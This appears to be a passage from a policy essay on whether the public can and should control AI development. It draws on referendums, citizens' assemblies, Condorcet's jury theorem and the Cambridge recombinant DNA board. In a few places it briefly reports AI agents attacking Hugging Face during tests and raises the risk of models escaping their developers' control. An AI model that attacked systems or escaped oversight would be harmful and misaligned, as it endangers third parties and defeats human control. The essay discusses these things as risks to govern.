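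SemiAnalysis expects local opposition to have more effect later. In Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), the firm found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. It expects another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, but construction hasn't started on most of that, so fewer developers could claim vested rights yet. Still, it considers a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to construction, so one state's permit office may matter more than hundreds of towns. In December, Morales (2026) still reported in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* that capacity would nearly double despite the bans.

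States can also take the decision away from towns. In November 2014 nearly 59 per cent of voters in Denton, Texas, voted to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, within the city. The following May the governor signed a law that overrode the ban. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves unless their rules conflict with general state laws. In 2015 the state supreme court ruled four to three that a state drilling law overrode local restrictions in Munroe Falls. Ohio's legislature could try to override local decisions on data centres too, though it would be defying voters who had just made their wishes very clear.

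Campaigners in Ohio want to prevent that with an amendment to the state constitution, which the legislature could not override. It would ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout the state. They hope to put it to a vote in 2027, but Kasler (2026) points out in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November has made this harder. The number of signatures they need is a percentage of the votes cast for governor, so it rose with turnout in the same election that showed how unpopular data centres were.

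### The reactor that never started

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The plant was complete and its fuel was already on site. They rejected it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the plant never operated.

Construction continued in Trenton even though opponents won the vote by 60 points, while a one-point win for opponents in Austria stopped a finished reactor. The outcomes differed because the two votes settled different kinds of decisions.

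Austria's parliament had passed a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start and then put that law to a referendum. Under the constitution, the law could not take effect if voters rejected it. Publicly owned electricity companies had built the plant, so no private developer could claim a vested right to run it. Switching on a reactor is also a single, visible act, and the country had no other plant that could start instead. Parliament voted unanimously that December to ban nuclear power, and attempts to revive Zwentendorf in the 1980s failed.

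Voters' understanding of the risk only partly explains the result. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some of his opponents probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed, and six months later he won an election with an increased majority, but the plant remained closed. Once voters had the right to decide, their reasons did not change the vote's legal effect.

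The referendum had no power over reactors in other countries, even those close enough for an accident to harm Austrians. Czechoslovakia began building the Temelín plant about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border in the 1980s, and the Czech Republic started it up in 2000 despite strong Austrian objections.

### Whether AI has an equivalent point

AI has no switch that is as visible and final. The start of a training run might seem the closest match, because an untrained model cannot escape or attack anything. But outsiders usually do not know when a run begins, companies carry out many runs, and a large run can be split among several sites.

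A model's release is easier to see, and the Commerce Department has shown that a government can stop one. But the model already exists by then. Its developer can keep using it, somebody might steal its weights, and it can do damage before its release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Blocking a release therefore leaves much of the danger inside the company, unlike refusing to start a reactor, which prevents the chain reaction that makes it dangerous.

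A law could create a more decisive point of control by requiring permission before a training run above a certain size. One refusal would then be enough to stop a model from being trained, if inspectors could detect unlicensed runs and other countries had similar rules. Otherwise, voters might stop one company only for another to train much the same model a few months later.

The US constitution has no procedure for a national referendum, but Californians could pass such a law by ballot initiative in their own state, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The governor cannot veto a ballot initiative, so Gavin Newsom could not have stopped SB 1047 if voters had passed it that way. Congress could still override a state law, and companies could move some training elsewhere, though the law might also cover models they offer to Californians.

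The industry would also fight much harder over such a vote than Prologis did in Trenton. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California initiative that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. They won with 59 per cent of the vote.

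## Would the public decide well, and which public?

If Californians voted on a limit for frontier AI, they would be deciding about a technology that few of them understand. They would also be deciding for billions of people elsewhere who had no vote. A public that gained control over AI could make poor decisions, or decisions that are good only for itself.

### The case against uninformed voters

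If a jury ignored the trial and convicted the defendant, most people would say that no government should enforce the verdict, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) applies the same standard to elections. His "competence principle" holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that is incompetent or made by incompetent people.

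Voters choose who governs, and everyone is subject to the result, including children, foreign residents and people who voted the other way. Brennan concludes that careless voters expose others to undue risk, as a doctor would by prescribing drugs on baseless advice. He would prefer a moderate "epistocracy", in which only people with enough political knowledge may vote, perhaps after passing an exam. He doesn't expect voters to improve by themselves, because studying the issues takes time and one vote almost never changes the result. This is the collective action problem Olson described, applied to acquiring knowledge instead of contributing money.

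David Estlund, another philosopher, objects that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Brennan answers that he wants to keep power from the incompetent, which doesn't require handing it to experts. Estlund also argues that reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line, and that those who passed an exam might share biases that outweighed their knowledge. This could happen with AI, since an exam on machine learning would favour people who work for AI companies or invest in them. Brennan accepts that restricting the vote may be unjust, but thinks universal suffrage is worse.

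Critics have also questioned whether Brennan's remedy fits the problem. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* argues that he has not shown today's voters to be incompetent in the relevant way. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting the vote couldn't guarantee a competent decision. It puts more of the burden on political parties, because voters can easily choose well when the parties are sound.

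Brennan's argument also counts against some of the people who control AI now. His principle covers decisions that governments enforce, but one of his reasons for it, that nobody should negligently expose others to serious risk, applies to companies too. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the tests in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brennan's own model of a competent decision-making body is a jury, made up of ordinary people who have heard the evidence. So his argument, though strong against voting in ignorance, is weak against a citizens' assembly.

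### Whether a diverse group can outperform experts

The best-known reply to arguments like Brennan's is Hélène Landemore's 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. Landemore, who with Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI, argues that a group's ability depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able each of them is. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people use a switchblade and another notices the marks that glasses have left on a witness's nose, details that twelve lawyers might have missed.

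A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the right answer is 30. Three experts who trained together guess 38, 40 and 42, while three people with different backgrounds guess 5, 17 and 65. Each expert is closer to the truth than any of the others. But the experts' average is 40 and the others' average is 29, because the experts all guess too high while the others' errors mostly cancel out.

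Landemore also draws on computer simulations, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, in which a random group of problem-solvers did better than a group of the best ones, who tended to get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later argued that the theorem Hong and Page built on this result was trivial and showed nothing about real groups. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. People can do this with a crossword, but researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a frontier model is safe.

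Landemore also argues, without relying on the theorem, that it is safer to include everyone because nobody knows in advance which problems politics will raise or which experts will be needed. This argument suits broad questions about AI, which may affect jobs, war and children all at once. It gives less reason to let lay people settle a technical question, such as how to test whether a model can copy itself.

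### When more voters make things worse

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem assumes that a question has a right answer, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of 101 voters is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is:

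P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 51 to 101

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 101.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

A large electorate is almost certain to be right if its voters do slightly better than a coin toss, and almost certain to be wrong if they do slightly worse. In the second case, adding voters makes a wrong decision even more likely.

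Correct beliefs therefore matter much more once people have power. Raising the accuracy of 101 people from 45 to 55 per cent each has no effect on a decision they have no say in, but if they make the decision, it raises the chance of a right one from 16 to 84 per cent. So correct beliefs can be necessary for good public control even though they are not enough to gain it. But voters don't all have to study AI. Some can rely on a belief about whom to listen to, like Sally in Brennan's example, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows a sister she has good reason to trust.

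For a new technology, the most important assumption is that voters are more likely to be right than wrong. People have no experience of losing control of an AI system, and most of what they know about it comes from a few companies, news outlets and films. If those sources mislead them, most people may be wrong at once.

Shared sources also undermine the assumption that voters judge independently. Suppose the news is accurate three times out of four, and each voter is right 65 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 25 per cent when it is misleading. Each voter is then right 55 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 such voters would be right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they judged independently. A million voters would do no better, because nearly all of the majority's mistakes come from misleading news.

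Teaching people more about AI might not help much either, since most courses focus on how to use it. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four prominent frameworks for AI education, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor. All four concentrated on using AI well and checking its output, and none gave much attention to taking part in decisions about it. Someone could pass a course based on these frameworks without learning how to judge whether a company should train a more powerful model.

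The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a model can help someone make a virus. How much risk to accept in return for faster medical research is partly a matter of values, on which experts have no special authority. In the earlier game between two labs, the public wanted to stop at a lower risk than the labs did, although they all agreed on the facts, so giving the decision to whoever knew the facts best would not have settled their disagreement.

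### A lay board and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. Biologists disagreed about whether an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. After heated public hearings, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a board of residents to study the danger.

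The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. He had decided against a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and most people who knew the subject would already have a settled view. He had also decided against mixing supporters with opponents, because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. Two doctors also served on the board, but nobody on it had experience of biological research, Cambridge Day reports.

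The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions. Experiments at the second-highest level of containment would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, as Joseph Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. Laboratories would also have to monitor their workers' health and check whether altered organisms had escaped.

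The board could only advise, so it would rank at L1 on the Democracy Levels. But the council adopted its proposals in February, after defeating the mayor's attempt to ban the research completely (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The new law prohibited the most dangerous class of experiments and created a committee to oversee the rest. Unlike the federal guidelines, it also covered private companies (Distillations, *The People vs. Recombinant DNA*, 2025).

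Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Others resented the result. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the virologist David Baltimore complaining that the city forbade work that was legal under the federal guidelines. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere while the university's laboratory was unfinished.

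The rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away, and *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that they helped anchor it in Cambridge. The biotechnology company Biogen chose the city in 1980 partly because other towns might still restrict the research, while Cambridge had already settled the matter. The city had accidentally repealed its rules by then, and Biogen worked with officials to restore them. Lenders also wanted to know that a factory would keep its permits, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). But being near Harvard and MIT was another strong reason for companies to come. The case shows that strict rules need not ruin an industry, but it only suggests that they can help one.

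No known public health crisis has resulted from the technique, and federal officials soon relaxed their guidelines so much that Harvard never used its new laboratory for the research. This outcome doesn't show that the board decided well, since it would have been the same if the board had approved the research without thinking. Brennan's standard is how people decide, not whether they turn out to be right. By that standard the board did well, because it heard both sides at length and persuaded people who disagreed with one another that it had been fair.

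It also missed the risk of deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" this possibility. A varied group of residents apparently missed the same risk as the scientists, which counts against Landemore's hopes for diversity. This may be partly because the city had asked the board mainly about accidents and containment. The board said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its task. A citizens' assembly on AI could fail in the same way if its organisers asked only about the dangers they had already thought of.

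### How much deliberation changes minds

Cambridge did not survey its board before and after the hearings. Deliberative polls measure changes of opinion by asking a random sample of people the same questions before and after they study and discuss a subject.

Some of the changes have been large. In 2019 a project called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas to discuss national policy. Support among the Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 per cent before the event to 40 per cent after it. A comparison group that did not attend changed much less, so news during that period probably doesn't explain the shift.

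South Korea used a similar method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against nuclear power but promised to respect the result. A sample of 471 people studied the question for about a month. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent and support for abandoning them rose from 28 to 41 per cent, as nearly everyone who had been undecided chose a side. Construction resumed, but about half of the participants wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so they were not simply voting for or against the technology.

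The measured changes on AI look smaller. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Beforehand, 49.8 per cent of the 393 American participants thought that AI had a positive impact. Afterwards, the figure was "over 50 percent", according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. The Stanford lab says that opinion shifted substantially on only some of the forum's questions.

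The percentage of people who hold a view can barely change even when many people change their minds. If 80 people switch from positive to negative and 80 switch the other way, the percentage stays the same. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should study this reshuffling as well as whether people move closer together or further apart.

None of these figures shows that people's opinions became more accurate. Discussion can raise each person's chance of being right, which under Condorcet's theorem makes the majority more likely to be right. But it also makes people's mistakes less independent, because one persuasive speaker or slanted briefing can mislead the whole group. That is a reason to worry when an AI company helps organise a forum on AI, as Meta did.

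### People who bear the risk but have no vote

Deliberation can make a public better informed, but someone still has to decide who belongs to it. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that because we often can't know whom a decision will affect until after it is made, the only safe course is to include almost everyone in almost every decision. This is less absurd for a frontier model than for a village library, because the model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a virus, and either could harm people in any country.

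Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* relies on a weaker version, in which people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and understand the reasons for it, but not necessarily to vote on it.

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, but more than three-quarters of the world's people live in other countries. (People in China bear the risks too, and they have no competitive national elections in which to object.) Even an American public that understood AI perfectly might not protect foreigners. Take the earlier example of a release that brings a company and its customers $5 billion but does $10 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. Suppose the customers and owners are all American:

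| | Gain | Expected damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Everyone else | $0 | $9.6 billion | −$9.6 billion |

If Americans thought only of their own country, they would vote to release the model, and the world as a whole would lose $5 billion. Real voters care somewhat about foreigners, but an American election doesn't require them to. Brennan's and Goodin's reasoning both imply that the foreigners could fairly complain that others had imposed a risk on them.

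According to a Just Security essay, it is a tragedy that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. Most governments fear that strict rules would drive AI companies elsewhere. Voters in Nigeria or Peru have almost no leverage. Europeans have some because the companies want to sell to them, and voters in Taiwan and the Netherlands may have more because their governments can restrict exports of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

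### The United Nations and global assemblies

The United Nations gives most countries their only formal place in discussions of AI. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unanimously adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but may not tell governments what to do, and the dialogue is for discussion. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, but the assembly can't pass laws that bind its members. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that the United States rejected attempts by international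 bodies to take central control of AI.

The essay at Just Security proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons. The agency would have real authority, but only over governments that joined. The essay concedes that AI is harder to define and easier to hide than nuclear material, and that governments negotiated the nuclear agency when Hiroshima was a recent memory. The new agency would also represent governments, and some governments don't represent their people.

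A global citizens' assembly would represent people directly. One on climate change met in 2021, with 100 members chosen by a lottery designed to reflect the world's population. It presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow but had no formal part in the negotiations. If a similar assembly on AI matched the world's population, about 4 of its 100 members would be American, and India and China would have 17 or 18 each. That seems fair by the all-affected principle, but it would give the American government little reason to obey the assembly.

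AI companies have already consulted people outside the countries that lead in AI. According to Meta, 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in its 2024 forum, which discussed how AI agents should interact with users and personalise what they do. So consulting people in these countries is practical, though this forum, like the companies' others, was only about how AI should behave.

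### Future generations

Future generations have the most at stake, since a disaster that ended humanity would prevent them from existing, but they cannot vote or join an assembly. Some governments have appointed officials to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. Hungary created a stronger office in 2008, but within four years parliament had reduced it to a deputy post under the general ombudsman. The office depended on the support of living politicians because future people could not defend it.

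Representing them would not settle what to do about AI either. They would want to avoid extinction, but they might also want medicines and wealth that a long delay would put off. Taking them seriously mainly means giving more weight to irreversible mistakes.

### Whether deliberation is too slow

The practical objection to all this is that it may take too long. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep up with technologies that advance faster than the law. The Cambridge board took about five months, and South Korea's whole process took about three months after the government had decided to consult the public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei feared a serious danger from AI agents within six to twelve months. A global assembly would have to recruit and brief people in dozens of languages,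 and it might report after the models it had discussed were obsolete.

Advocates reply that the public can set limits before anyone needs to apply them. Dutch rules, for example, say that a dangerous industrial site should not expose people in nearby homes to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death each year from an accident. Choosing that number was a political decision, and engineers then calculate whether a site meets it. An assembly could also decide how likely a loss of control may be before an AI company has to stop, and outside testers could judge each new model against that limit within days.

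This would also answer part of Brennan's objection, because experts would estimate the risk and lay people would decide how much was acceptable. But estimates of the risk from a frontier model differ enormously, whereas engineers have records of many industrial accidents. Companies might also dispute what a limit meant, as OpenAI did when a watchdog accused it of breaking its own safety plan.

Limits set in advance can cover only the dangers people foresee, and the people of Cambridge did not foresee deliberate misuse. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. He recommended keeping decisions flexible and easy to reverse. For AI, that might mean releasing models through an API instead of publishing their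 weights. It might also mean requiring the company to wait for an assembly to consider any danger testers find that the limits don't cover.

Cambridge paused the riskier experiments before the board began its work and extended the pause until the board had reported. Harvard and MIT were able to wait about seven months. A leading AI company is unlikely to wait that long unless the same pause binds its competitors, including those in China. Neither a city council nor a global citizens' assembly has the power to impose a pause on all of them.
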